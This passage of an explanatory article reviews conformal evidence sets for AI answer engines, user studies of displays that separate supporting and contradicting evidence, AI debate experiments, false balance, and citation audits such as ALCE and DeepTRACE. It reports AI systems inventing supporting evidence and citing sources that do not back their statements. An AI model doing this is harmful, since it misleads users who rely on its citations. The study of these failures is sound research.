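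The guarantee also averages over the sets of calibration claims that a developer might draw. With 1,000 calibration claims and a 90% target, actual coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates. With 19 claims, their formula implies that about one set in twelve gives coverage below 80%. The small example above is useful for explaining the method, but 19 claims are too few to calibrate a system for deployment.

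### Where coverage fell short

FEVER, the collection of claims written from Wikipedia introductions, was a harder test. Jenkins and Cardei calibrated their method on 1,500 FEVER claims and tested it on 1,500 others. With a 90% target, coverage was 83.3% for support and 81.5% for contradiction. The worst result was 67.3%, for contradiction with an 80% target.

Both samples came from FEVER, but the guarantee probably failed because the claims were in the dataset's original order, so the calibration and test claims may have been about different Wikipedia pages. When Jenkins and Cardei shuffled the claims and repeated the test five times, support coverage rose to an average of 0.886, close enough to the target that chance could account for the difference. Contradiction coverage rose only to 0.836, which looks too far from the target to be due to chance, so the two samples probably still differed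 in some way.

They also tried to repair the failure by grouping claims by the first letter of the Wikipedia page's title and giving each letter with at least 30 calibration claims its own threshold. Support coverage at the 90% target rose from 0.833 to 0.869. It is hard to see how a developer would apply this to questions about the open web. They also chose the repair after seeing the failure and tested it only on the support side, so the result helps explain the failure more than it shows how to fix it.

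Using a weaker scorer, not trained on FEVER, had a smaller effect on coverage. On VitaminC at the 90% target, support coverage was 0.877, and the average support set doubled to 6.71 passages. In theory, a weaker scorer should produce larger sets but still reach 90% coverage, because the guarantee should hold for any scorer. The shortfall persisted over five draws, which suggests that the calibration and test claims in VitaminC aren't perfectly exchangeable either. The calibration claims came from the dataset's training file and the test claims from its validation file.

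The weaker scorer harmed verdicts much more. On claims with evidence on only one side, accuracy fell from 0.898 with the original scorer to 0.516 with the weaker one. Requiring a larger margin before giving a verdict raised the original scorer's accuracy from 0.901 to 0.929 among the claims it still decided. The weaker scorer's accuracy fell to 0.363, because it tended to be wrong where its margins were largest. Developers therefore can't make up for a bad scorer by requiring a larger margin.

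Even the 0.898 means little, because 803 of the 804 VitaminC claims used to calculate it are supported, and a system that always answered "supported" would score 99.9%. FEVER is a better test of verdicts because its three labels are about equally common. On it, the conformal system was right 80.2% of the time and the one-best-passage method 80.5%, so calibration made little difference to the verdict. The support-only method was right 57.7% of the time, because it can never answer "contradicted". Jenkins and Cardei sum up the difference as "coverage is guaranteed; verdicts are earned", but their FEVER results show that the coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability.

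Thresholds also transfer badly between datasets. Support coverage was 0.779 when a threshold calibrated on FEVER was applied to VitaminC, and 0.935 when one calibrated on VitaminC was applied to FEVER. The FEVER threshold is a support probability of 0.595, which excludes many supporting passages that the scorer underrates on VitaminC. The VitaminC threshold is only 0.082, which is looser than FEVER needs. A company that calibrates on a public dataset and then deploys on its customers' questions could therefore have a threshold that is too strict or too loose, and it would need to label some of those questions to find out which.

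Changing the search system can cause the same problem. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction to select retrieved passages that probably came from the correct source. This improved answers by up to 6% on some datasets, but they warn that the guarantee does not hold in general, because it requires exchangeability, which depends on how the retriever is set up.

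Irrelevant passages do much less harm. Jenkins and Cardei replaced the six random extras in each pool with passages that shared words with the claim, chosen by BM25, a standard keyword search method. Support coverage stayed at 0.921 because the method judges each passage separately, so adding passages can't remove a true one from the set. The average support set grew only from 3.26 to 3.58 passages.

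### The live pilot

All of these tests started from pools assembled by someone else. To try a real search, Jenkins and Cardei turned 60 VitaminC claims into questions. For each question, BM25 fetched eight passages from a collection of 15,000. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote answers and split them into 194 atomic claims. Jenkins and Cardei reused the VitaminC thresholds unchanged, with a 90% target. Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, judged which passages supported or contradicted each claim.

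The search found no supporting passage for 176 of the 194 claims. The guarantee does not apply to these claims, and no threshold can recover a passage that the search did not find. The support set included a supporting passage for 17 of the other 18 claims, and the contradiction set included a contradicting passage for 35 of the 36 claims that had one in the search results. With only 18 claims, the true rate for support could be anywhere from about 74% to 99%.

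The verdicts were poor. The system called more than half of the 176 claims "supported", and it never withheld a verdict on the 142 claims with no evidence on either side, though it should have done so for all of them. The loose thresholds probably caused this. A passage needed a support probability of only 0.082 to enter the support set, so at least one of eight passages would often qualify, and with δ at zero, a single passage in either set nearly always produces a verdict. On FEVER, where the support threshold was much stricter, the system withheld a verdict on 73% of the claims that had no evidence.

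The pilot is weaker evidence about real products than these numbers suggest, because 170 of the 194 claims were remarks by the model about missing context, which no passage could be expected to support. A better search system and a stronger model would produce more claims worth checking. Still, an answer engine will sometimes make claims that no passage in its pool supports, and users most need to know about those.

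If the pool contains support, the support set will probably contain it too. But the set can also consist entirely of passages that offer no support, and a user could easily assume otherwise. An interface that labeled the set "Supporting evidence" would mislead people when the search had found no support.

### One-sided conformal methods

Earlier conformal methods for language models deal only with support, and most of them delete doubtful claims from the answer instead of showing passages. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) splits GPT-4's answers into claims, scores the model's confidence in each and removes the least certain, using the same rank formula to set the threshold. On short biographies, the share of answers with no errors rose from 30% to 80%, and most of the claims were kept. *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation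 via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2025) also uses the retrieved passages. It gives a claim a high score if some passage is similar in meaning to both the claim and the question. This kept up to 60% more claims at the same level of reliability. But a passage can be similar to a claim without supporting it, and the passage that gives 40,627 cases would probably score almost as well as the one that gives 40,625.

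Deleting unsupported claims can leave little or nothing of an answer. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied this kind of filter to systems that search in several steps. With a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% of answers contained only supported claims, compared with between 56% and 76% without the filter. However, an empty answer counts as fully supported, and between 49% and 90% of the answers were empty. They calibrated on 30 questions at a time, so k was 30 and the worst calibration answer set the threshold.

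Rehman and Yeh (2026) found the same problem with a newer model in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*. They repeated the test with GPT-6 Luna, which decided when to search again. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, filtering at the 95% target left only 17% of answers with any content. Of those, 89% were fully supported, compared with 65% of the unfiltered answers.

When the scorer is weak, Conformal Evidence Sets meets its statistical guarantee by showing nearly everything, whereas a filter does so by deleting nearly everything. Showing too much seems better for readers who are willing to check, because they can still see the evidence, but neither result is much use to someone who only wants an answer.

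In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filters on biographies, mathematics problems and search queries. The guarantee no longer held when the data changed or when they added distracting material. They also found that small entailment models scored claims as well as or better than large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. That is encouraging for Conformal Evidence Sets, which uses a scorer of this type.

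The most similar work may be *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025), which also filters passages instead of claims. Its method cut retrieved text by up to two-thirds while meeting its coverage target, but it is designed to shorten what the model reads and has no separate set for contradictions.

*CiteGuard* offers a guarantee closer to what a user might expect. It limits the share of unsupported claims among those the system accepts, so the guarantee covers the claims that appear with a citation. On FEVER and Natural Questions, it reduced that share from about 30% to below 10% and kept 86% to 92% of the supported claims. But like the other filters, it tests only for support.

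## What reviewers do when support and contradiction are shown apart

Jenkins and Cardei didn't test Conformal Evidence Sets with reviewers, so evidence on how people use two-sided displays has to come from other tools. The closest study is *Attribution Gradients* (2025), in which Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues built an interface that lists excerpts for and against each claim in an AI answer, and had 20 people use it.

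The interface extends OpenSciLM, a question-answering system that draws on 45 million open-access research papers. A reader clicks an icon beside a sentence to split it into atomic claims, then clicks a claim to see excerpts from the cited papers. GPT-4o picks out the excerpts and sorts them into four colour-coded kinds:

- Black excerpts are direct support, where the paper's own evidence backs the claim.
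- Grey excerpts are indirect support, where the paper refers to other work that backs the claim.
- Red excerpts are direct contradictions, where the paper's own evidence goes against the claim.
- Pink excerpts are indirect contradictions, where the paper refers to other work that goes against the claim.

The reader can filter the list to one colour. A button beside each excerpt opens the paper's PDF next to the answer, scrolled to the highlighted passage, with a short note on how the passage relates to the claim. She can sometimes go from an indirect excerpt to the paper it refers to.

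One of their examples is the claim that RAG systems are a solution for answering open-ended complex questions. Where an ordinary answer would give this claim a citation number, the interface shows 13 supporting excerpts and 5 contradicting ones. According to one contradicting excerpt, answer engines miss around half of the core sub-questions of a complex question. Strictly, this limits the claim without contradicting it, because a system that misses half of the sub-questions could still be a partial solution. But a reader would want to know about it before repeating the claim.

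### Better revisions from unreliable labels

Most of the 20 participants were graduate students at a US university, and 18 had taken a course in AI or language processing. Each participant used Attribution Gradients to revise a paragraph of one AI answer and existing tools to revise a paragraph of another. They corrected the text and added detail as if to share it with a colleague. The existing tools were ChatDOC, a chatbot that answers questions about PDFs and links to the relevant passages, and a table from the literature search tool Elicit that summarised each paper. An expert from outside the research team graded the revisions without knowing which tools the participants had used.

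| Measure | Attribution Gradients | Existing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before opening a paper | 103 seconds | 152 seconds |
| Average number of papers opened | 4.47 | 1.29 |
| Median time per visit to a paper | 103 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Average number of facts added | 4.40 | 3.25 |
| Times anyone copied text word for word | 9 | 33 |
| Participants who added a wrong fact | 0 | 5 |
| Average grade for the revision (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 2.35 |

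The difference in grades is large. A second judge, one of the researchers, also didn't know which tools had produced each text and found nearly the same gap (3.9 against 2.6). Participants found the task about equally easy either way. There were too few corrections to the original answer to show that the interface helps people find errors.

The task somewhat favoured Attribution Gradients, because it rewarded adding detail from papers and the interface puts excerpts from papers directly under each claim. Participants could also paste in the chatbot's text without opening any papers, which probably explains part of the gap in papers opened.

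These results seem stranger given the audit that Kambhamettu and colleagues ran on their own labels. One of them checked all 61 excerpts that the system had attached to one sentence of an answer. An excerpt passed if it was precise evidence for or against the sentence's claim and was in the right category. Of the 33 excerpts labelled as direct support, 6 passed, 19 were on topic but weren't precise evidence, and the rest included duplicates, bare assertions and one direct contradiction. Among the other excerpts, 3 of the 20 labelled as indirect support passed, as did 1 of the 2 labelled as indirect contradiction and none of the 6 labelled as direct contradiction.

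The audit is small and used a strict standard. For example, it rejected results on a neighbouring task that made the claim more plausible but didn't test it. On a looser test, two of the researchers judged 21 of 40 excerpts from the study relevant to their claims. Six red labels are too few to estimate an error rate, but if half of the system's red labels were right, the chance that all six would be wrong is under 2%.

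Most participants never filtered for direct contradictions. Only two did so at some point, compared with nine who filtered for direct support and eight for indirect support.

Participants did read some of the contradicting excerpts in the full list, though. After viewing one, five participants added a limitation of an evaluation method to their text, and four added cases in which large models beat the small, specialised ones that the answer recommended. This can happen even when an excerpt is wrongly labelled. The excerpt about missed sub-questions doesn't contradict the claim, but someone who reads it will probably write a more careful sentence.

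Kambhamettu and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes less from accurate labels than from how the excerpts are organised. Their data fit that explanation, but they also fit the possibility that people write better summaries when the papers are one click away and that the colours add little. Seven participants noticed a wrong label, and nobody put a wrong fact into a revision made with the interface. But the participants had studied AI and were reading papers about AI. A patient reading about a drug would find it much harder to notice that a red excerpt doesn't contradict anything.

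### Lower trust without more editing

*PaperTrail* shows gaps in an answer rather than evidence against it. It matches the answer's claims with claims from the papers. Teal cards show relevant findings that the answer includes, and red cards show those it leaves out. A bar shows the share of relevant findings included. The interface also marks claims in the answer that it can't match to the papers.

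PaperTrail's designers tested it with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that Google's Gemini had written about four papers on missions to Mars. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against possible criticism from reviewers. Participants edited one draft using PaperTrail and the other using an interface with ordinary source links, where clicking a highlighted sentence showed its source passage.

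Participants' average trust in the language model was 3.68 on a seven-point scale after using PaperTrail, compared with 4.22 after using the ordinary links. Yet they kept about as much of the draft in both cases. The study measured reliance as the similarity between the draft and the final text, where 1 means no edits. Reliance averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference well within chance. Participants' confidence in the final text didn't change much either, and they rated PaperTrail less usable (4.48 against 5.05).

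The reliance measure can't show whether people who became suspicious acted on it, because it only counts changed words, whether or not the changes were right. Someone who checks every claim, finds them all correct and leaves the draft alone gets the same score as someone who never checks. Someone who corrects the one wrong number scores almost the same as both. The result does show that PaperTrail didn't make people rewrite more, which its designers attribute partly to the effort of learning a crowded interface in limited time.

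The usability problems are probably worse than the results suggest. Of the 38 people who finished the study, the researchers excluded 12 because they rushed through without using the tools, entered gibberish, or couldn't engage with the information because of delays. An answer took around 90 seconds to process unless the participant chose a question prepared in advance. Although people who give up on a slow, complicated tool are a problem for the experiment, the tool's likely users include such people.

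### Arguments for and against

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an older study, tested two-sided explanations more directly. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a game in which people write statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players.

One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia. A third saw a short GPT-3.5 explanation of whether each claim was true, and these explanations had the right verdict 78% of the time. A fourth saw two explanations side by side, one for the claim and one against it. The last group saw the passages and the single explanation. The table gives the share of correct judgements, split by whether the single explanation had the right verdict.

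| What participants saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

People shown a single explanation tended to follow it, so their accuracy was 87% when it was right and 35%, worse than a coin toss, when it was wrong. Showing both arguments reduced this overreliance, raising accuracy to 56% in the cases where the single explanation was wrong, but it lowered accuracy to 73% in the cases where it was right. It was also no better than showing the retrieved passages, which led to slightly higher accuracy when the explanation was right and about the same accuracy when it was wrong.

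On these figures, two arguments give better overall accuracy than one explanation only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time. GPT-3.5 was wrong less often than that, and current models are much better. So a two-sided display is hard to justify by average accuracy. It makes more sense when a mistaken "yes" does much more harm than a mistaken "no", or when a user faces the kind of question that the model gets wrong.

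Participants mostly chose by comparing the arguments, and about 42% of their written reasons were that one side was more convincing. In another 27%, both arguments gave the same answer because the model couldn't make a case for the wrong side even when told to, which was a useful clue. In other cases, the model made up the evidence it needed. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for wins, and the supporting argument repeated it, although he ranked fifth. A system that has to fill both sides will sometimes produce evidence like this, but one that quotes passages can leave a side empty.

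### Hiding the verdict

In Si's experiment, the group that saw both arguments was not given a verdict. Seeing both arguments could have reduced overreliance, but so could having no verdict to accept.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports an experiment in which 302 people estimated how likely each of 12 houses was to belong to a low, medium or high price band. They had help from a model that was wrong on half of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it. A second group saw the evidence but not the prediction. A third saw evidence for and against all three price bands, also without the prediction.

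When people could see the model's prediction, they agreed with the model on 74% of the houses it got wrong. Hiding the prediction cut this to 54%, and adding evidence on the other price bands barely changed it, to 53%. The drop in overreliance therefore seems to come from hiding the prediction.

People who saw evidence on all three options disagreed with the model on 24% of the houses it got right, compared with 41% for people who saw evidence for only one option. They also estimated probabilities slightly more accurately than either of the other groups. However, the people who saw evidence for one option weren't told which price band it referred to, and many ignored it. A clearer label might have closed much of the gap.

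If the same holds for cited sources, a tool that puts a verdict above its support and contradiction sets may lose most of the reduction in overreliance. Conformal Evidence Sets gives a verdict on each claim, so it would be worth testing whether its verdicts have this effect before building the method into a product.

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) found no benefit from showing people evidence for and against. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. One group received no help. The others received a recommendation, evidence for and against, both, or buttons that opened the evidence for and the evidence against separately. He scored the estimates so that 0 is perfect and always answering "50%" gives 0.25. The group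 with only a recommendation did best, at 0.173, and the group with buttons did worst, at 0.230, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Each person made only four estimates, which makes the scores noisy.

Of the 91 people with buttons, 57 opened the evidence in every round. They usually opened both sides within a few seconds of each other, so few people seem to have looked at only the side they agreed with. The evidence changed how they reasoned. When asked how they had decided, people without help mentioned about three characteristics on average, while those with buttons mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz suspects that people left some of their thinking to the tool, the opposite of what showing both sides is supposed to achieve.

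Both experiments used facts such as the age of a house or a person's working hours as evidence, so participants had no sources to open. The results show how people weigh points for and against, but not whether they notice that a citation is misleading.

### Two AI advisers on opposite sides

In more recent experiments, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which one is right. Researchers call this AI debate, and mostly study it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. It also tests what people do with an organised case for and against a claim.

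In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the pandemic and half were sceptical. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, one that a claim was true and the other that it was false. Both cited reference sources, and the participant could question either one. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random.

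Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two advisers debated, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The benefit was clearest for people with mainstream views, who finished at 71% accuracy with two advisers and 56% with one. For sceptics, the difference was under five points and could be due to chance. People with mainstream views were also less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, doing so in 9% of debates compared with 23% of single-adviser sessions.

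However, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, far more often than people would tolerate from an answer engine. Judging by the session counts, people ended up right 84% of the time when the single adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it didn't. If those rates held, one adviser would do as well as a debate once it was right in about 70% of cases. Si's figures put that threshold lower, at 60%. Both thresholds are rough, because people would probably trust a more accurate adviser more, which would make its remaining errors more harmful.

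In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less political subjects such as supersonic aircraft. They recruited 507 people across five experiments and arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about the subject. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With a single adviser, which again argued for each side equally often, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

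The 16-point rise is statistically significant, but the final score of 57.6% could still be the result of guessing, because the percentages imply that only 92 people read a debate in this condition. Debate may have made people give up a false belief without reliably leading them to the right one. The group that read debates also started ten points below the other group, so it had more room to improve.

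Combining several people's judgements improved accuracy more. Carro and colleagues used participants' individual answers to calculate how groups of them would have voted, giving more weight to more confident people. The accuracy of these calculated votes rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In the groups that actually met, discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterwards. For an organisation that has several reviewers check important claims, collecting separate votes may be cheaper and more accurate than holding a meeting.

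When AI models replaced the reviewers, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Separation, splitting or easier access

None of these studies isolates the effect of separating support from contradiction. To do that, researchers would have to give two groups the same claims, passages and links, but show one group a single mixed list of passages and the other group two labelled lists. In every comparison so far, either something else changed as well or nobody saw a mixed list.

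Attribution Gradients probably worked mainly because it made the sources easier to access. Readers seldom open ordinary citation links, but participants in that study jumped from an excerpt to its place in the PDF a median of seven times. They rated this feature among the most useful, and they were looking at the source each time they corrected the answer.

Gathering excerpts from several papers may also have helped people find support that was missing from a sentence's own citations. When Kambhamettu and colleagues examined 108 cited sentences from OpenSciLM's answers, the citations fully supported only 35 of them, but 78 had at least partial support among all the papers the answer cited. A reader who follows only the link at the end of a sentence would miss much of this support, so showing the other papers would help even when no source contradicts the sentence.

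*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) also supports making access easier. In the study, 208 people saw an AI system's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites, with two evidence documents that opened in the same window. They had to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the verdict was right or wrong and whether or not it came with an explanation. Those who trusted the system less tended to rely more on the documents.

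In a trial run, people became so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task and added a time limit to make them consider its verdict. Everyone in the main study had easy access to the documents, so the study can't show how much worse they would have done with ordinary links. It also measured what people found useful, which may differ from what makes them accurate.

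Less evidence supports splitting answers into claims. PaperTrail is the best test, because its comparison interface also let people open the passage behind a sentence. Splitting the answer and matching its claims with the papers made people more wary, but they found the tool harder to use and didn't make more edits. Their edits may have been better, but the study didn't measure that. Splitting may also be necessary for a good two-sided display, since a passage can support one half of a sentence and contradict the other.

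Participants rarely used the contradiction filter in Attribution Gradients, and few of the audited labels were correct. Both findings suggest that separating support from contradiction contributed little. Adding a third group that sees two lists with randomly assigned labels would test this. If that group revised texts just as well, the labels would not be helping. With so few correct labels, participants in the existing study may already have been close to that condition.

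A better classifier could change this. The study provides little evidence about how an accurate list of contradictions would affect people, because they can't benefit much from a list that doesn't contain any.

### False balance

Two columns of equal size can also make lopsided evidence look balanced. Suppose nine large trials find that a drug works and one small trial finds that it doesn't. If the display shows only the best passage for each side, a reader in a hurry may think the experts are split. Journalists call this false balance, and critics have long complained about it in news reports that give a fringe view as much space as the scientific consensus.

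AI systems can add another problem by filling the weaker column with material that doesn't belong there. A search for disagreement will nearly always return something, and a loose threshold like the one Conformal Evidence Sets needed on VitaminC then lets in passages that contradict nothing. The six failed contradictions in the Attribution Gradients audit show the same problem when a language model is the judge.

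Labelling errors also make lopsided evidence look more balanced than it is. Suppose 90 passages support a claim and 10 contradict it, and a scorer mislabels one in five passages on each side as the opposite. It will report 74 supporting passages and 26 contradicting ones, but 18 of those 26 actually support the claim. The column for the minority view is therefore less reliable, even though the scorer's error rate is the same on both sides.

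In Si's study, adding an argument for the wrong side and removing the verdict lowered people's accuracy by 14 points on claims that the model had judged correctly. Rahman's debates also gave a right and a wrong position equal room, yet people's accuracy improved. This may be because the debaters could attack each other's evidence and answer questions, so weak arguments were open to criticism. Every claim in both studies was simply true or false, so neither tested the typical case of false balance, where there is real evidence on both sides but much more on one.

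One remedy is to show the proportions. The citation index scite shows how many of the statements citing a paper support it, contrast with it or merely mention it. Consensus, a search engine for research papers, has a meter that shows how the papers it found divide on a yes-or-no question. A reader who sees nine papers on one side and one on the other is unlikely to think the papers are evenly split.

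If a tally counts every paper once, a survey of 30 students weighs as much as a trial with 10,000 patients, and five papers on the same data count five times. Labelling errors also distort the tally, so the split of 90 to 10 would appear on the meter as 74 to 26. Someone evaluating either product should therefore compare its labels with those of people who have read the papers. They should check each category separately, because contradictions are so rare that a product could mislabel many of them and still have high overall accuracy.

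Grading the evidence accounts for its quality as well as its quantity. Medical guideline panels often use GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence on a question as high, moderate, low or very low. An interface could weight each study by a similar grade, or just show its type, size and date beside the excerpt and let the reader judge. Readers seem to want this information. When Warren and colleagues removed source names from their documents, participants still tried to work out how reliable each source was.

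But an entailment scorer can't produce such grades, because it doesn't measure how a study was done. A confident press release gets a higher score than a careful paper that reports the same finding with caveats. Ranking passages by the scorer's probability would put the boldest wording at the top of each column, which could make false balance worse.

More specific labels would also help. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest adding categories such as partial support, clarification and background. The finding that answer engines miss half of the core sub-questions could then be shown as a limitation of the claim, and readers wouldn't have to wonder whether experts disagree about it. But a model would have to choose among more categories, and the audit found that it often failed with four.

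## Testing whether citations support the claims they follow

Researchers test citations by comparing each statement in an answer with the sources cited for it. In the first large audit of this kind, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people judge whether commercial answer engines' citations supported their sentences fully, partly or not at all. Human judging is slow and expensive, so Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) used an entailment model instead in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Their benchmark, ALCE, gives a language model a question and a set of 100-word passages, asks for an answer with citations, and computes two scores.

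Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. For each statement, an entailment model checks whether the cited passages, joined into one text, entail it. The statement scores 1 if they do, and 0 if they don't or if it has no citation.

Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support. A citation can count only if its statement is fully supported, and it must not be "irrelevant". ALCE treats a citation as irrelevant when both of these are true:

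- The cited passage does not support the statement on its own.
- The statement's other citations still support it when that passage is removed.

The rule therefore never penalises a second good source, even if one would have been enough. Gao and colleagues wanted this because readers may like to see several sources for a critical claim, such as medical advice. The rule also counts passages that support a claim only in combination. In the Rodney King example, neither Wikipedia page supports the claim alone, but removing either one leaves the claim unsupported, so both count.

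### Scoring an invented answer

Suppose a system writes five sentences about *Titanic* and attaches six citations to the two sample passages from Google Cloud's manual.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Fully supported? | Citations that contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Cameron directed *Titanic*. | Simple Wikipedia, Rotten Tomatoes | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It opened in December 1997. | Simple Wikipedia | Yes | 1 of 1 |
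| It won 11 Academy Awards. | Simple Wikipedia, Rotten Tomatoes | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It cost $200 million to make. | Rotten Tomatoes | No | 0 of 1 |
| It topped the US box office for 15 weeks. | None | No | None to count |

Three of the five sentences are fully supported, so recall is 0.60. Four of the six citations contribute, so precision is 0.67. The Rotten Tomatoes passage counts for the director but not for the awards, because it doesn't mention the awards and the Wikipedia passage supports that claim on its own.

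Papers often combine the two scores into citation F1. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual formula, twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which comes to 0.63 here. The combined figure is convenient for ranking systems, but it hides the difference between low recall, which leaves readers unable to check some sentences from their citations at all, and low precision, which wastes some of their clicks.

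Citation recall and precision don't measure how good an answer is. Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result. This scored 98.7% on both measures but contained only 18.9% of the correct short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. Answers can also improve while their citations get worse. On a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, ChatGPT covered more of the reference answers' claims when it wrote from memory and added citations afterwards (18.6% against 12.0%), but its citation recall fell from 51.1% to 15.5%.

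### Adding a score for contrary evidence

An answer can also get perfect scores while leaving out every source that disagrees with it. Suppose the candidate pool for the *Titanic* answer also included the fan page that lists ten Oscars and a magazine article that puts the budget at $250 million (both invented). The system could remove the useless Rotten Tomatoes citation from the awards sentence, change the budget citation to a page that gives $200 million, and cite a page that supports the box office claim. Recall and precision would both rise to 1, but the reader still wouldn't know that any source disagreed.

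A third score, the contradiction coverage that Jenkins and Cardei report for their evidence sets, would detect this. For a whole answer, it counts only the claims that have a contrary passage in the pool, and measures the share of them for which the system shows the user at least one such passage. Two of the five *Titanic* claims have a contrary passage, and the answer shows none for either claim, so it scores 0 both before and after the repairs. Showing the magazine article would raise the score to 0.50.

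An answer can score high without discussing every bad fan page. A link in a side list would be enough if the interface marks it as contrary evidence.

This score is harder to compute than the other two because an auditor has to know which pages the system retrieved. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands appear in AI search, cautions against treating displayed citations as a complete record of retrieval. An auditor could use the results of a separate search instead, but the score would then depend on that search too. A system could also avoid a low score by never retrieving pages that contradict its answer. Finally, someone has to label the contradictions correctly, which was the weakest part of the Attribution Gradients audit.

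### The complaints behind DeepTRACE

None of the audits described below computes contradiction coverage. The closest is DeepTRACE, which checks whether answers to debate questions present both sides. It grew out of *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025), the study discussed earlier, in which 21 experts used answer engines.

Each session in that study lasted 90 minutes. Participants first asked technical questions from their own field, so they could often tell when an answer was wrong. For these questions, they alternated between an answer engine and Google. They then asked debate questions that either matched or opposed their views. Someone who thought zoos should exist might have to ask, "Why should zoos not exist?"

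All 21 participants found citations to sources that didn't support the statements they were cited for. In one case, the participant knew the statement was true but couldn't find it in the source. Eighteen complained about claims without citations, and 14 said verifying the answers was extra work. One admitted not checking: "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it. I don't verify it."

Participants opened about one source per question with the answer engines, compared with 3.8 on Google. This comparison overstates their carelessness, because the answer engines displayed only 4.3 sources on average, and Google users usually have to open a page to get an answer. On debate questions, participants opened an average of 1.72 sources when the question went against their opinion but only 0.48 when it agreed with it, which suggests that people are less likely to check answers they already want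 to believe.

The study sorted the complaints into 16 findings and made 16 design recommendations. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turned the complaints that software could measure into eight scores. For example, the complaint about misattributed sources became citation accuracy, and the complaint about padded source lists became the share of sources never cited. *DeepTRACE* left out complaints about the interface because the text of an answer contains no information about it.

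### How DeepTRACE scores an answer

The audit software enters a question on a product's website and saves the answer, the citations and the list of sources. A language model splits the answer into statements and marks as relevant those that help answer the question. The software then downloads the full text of each source and builds two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources a language model judged to support it.

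Most of the scores come from comparing these grids:

- **Unsupported statements:** the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports.
- **Citation accuracy:** the share of citations whose source supports the statement.
- **Citation thoroughness:** of all the pairs in which a source supports a statement, the share that the answer cites.
- **Uncited sources:** the share of listed sources that the answer never cites.
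- **Source necessity:** the share of listed sources needed to cover every supported statement.

The original *Titanic* answer would score 40% for unsupported statements and 67% for citation accuracy. It would score 100% for thoroughness, because it cites every source that supports each statement, and 50% for source necessity, because the Wikipedia passage alone supports all three supported sentences.

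The judge considers one source at a time, so DeepTRACE is stricter than ALCE about combined evidence.

The other three scores concern the text. One is the share of statements that are relevant. The other two apply to debate questions and measure whether an answer is one-sided or overconfident. An answer is one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for each side, and overconfident if it is one-sided and written in the most confident of five tones.

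### What DeepTRACE found

The audit tested nine systems on the same 303 questions, 168 on debate topics and 135 from the experts' fields. The table gives the main results, as of August 2025, for five deep research modes, which search at length and write long reports, and for GPT-5's ordinary web search.

| System | One-sided answers | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Uncited sources |
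|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 0.0% |
| YouChat, deep research | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5, web search | 69.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 51.7% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 32.6% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 14.5% |

In the ordinary search modes of Perplexity, You.com and Bing, citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 68%.

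GPT-5's mode with a longer research process raised citation accuracy from 31.4% in the other mode to 79.1%, so a product's citations depend on how it searches and writes as well as on the model. But more searching doesn't always help. YouChat listed 57 sources per answer and never cited two-thirds of them.

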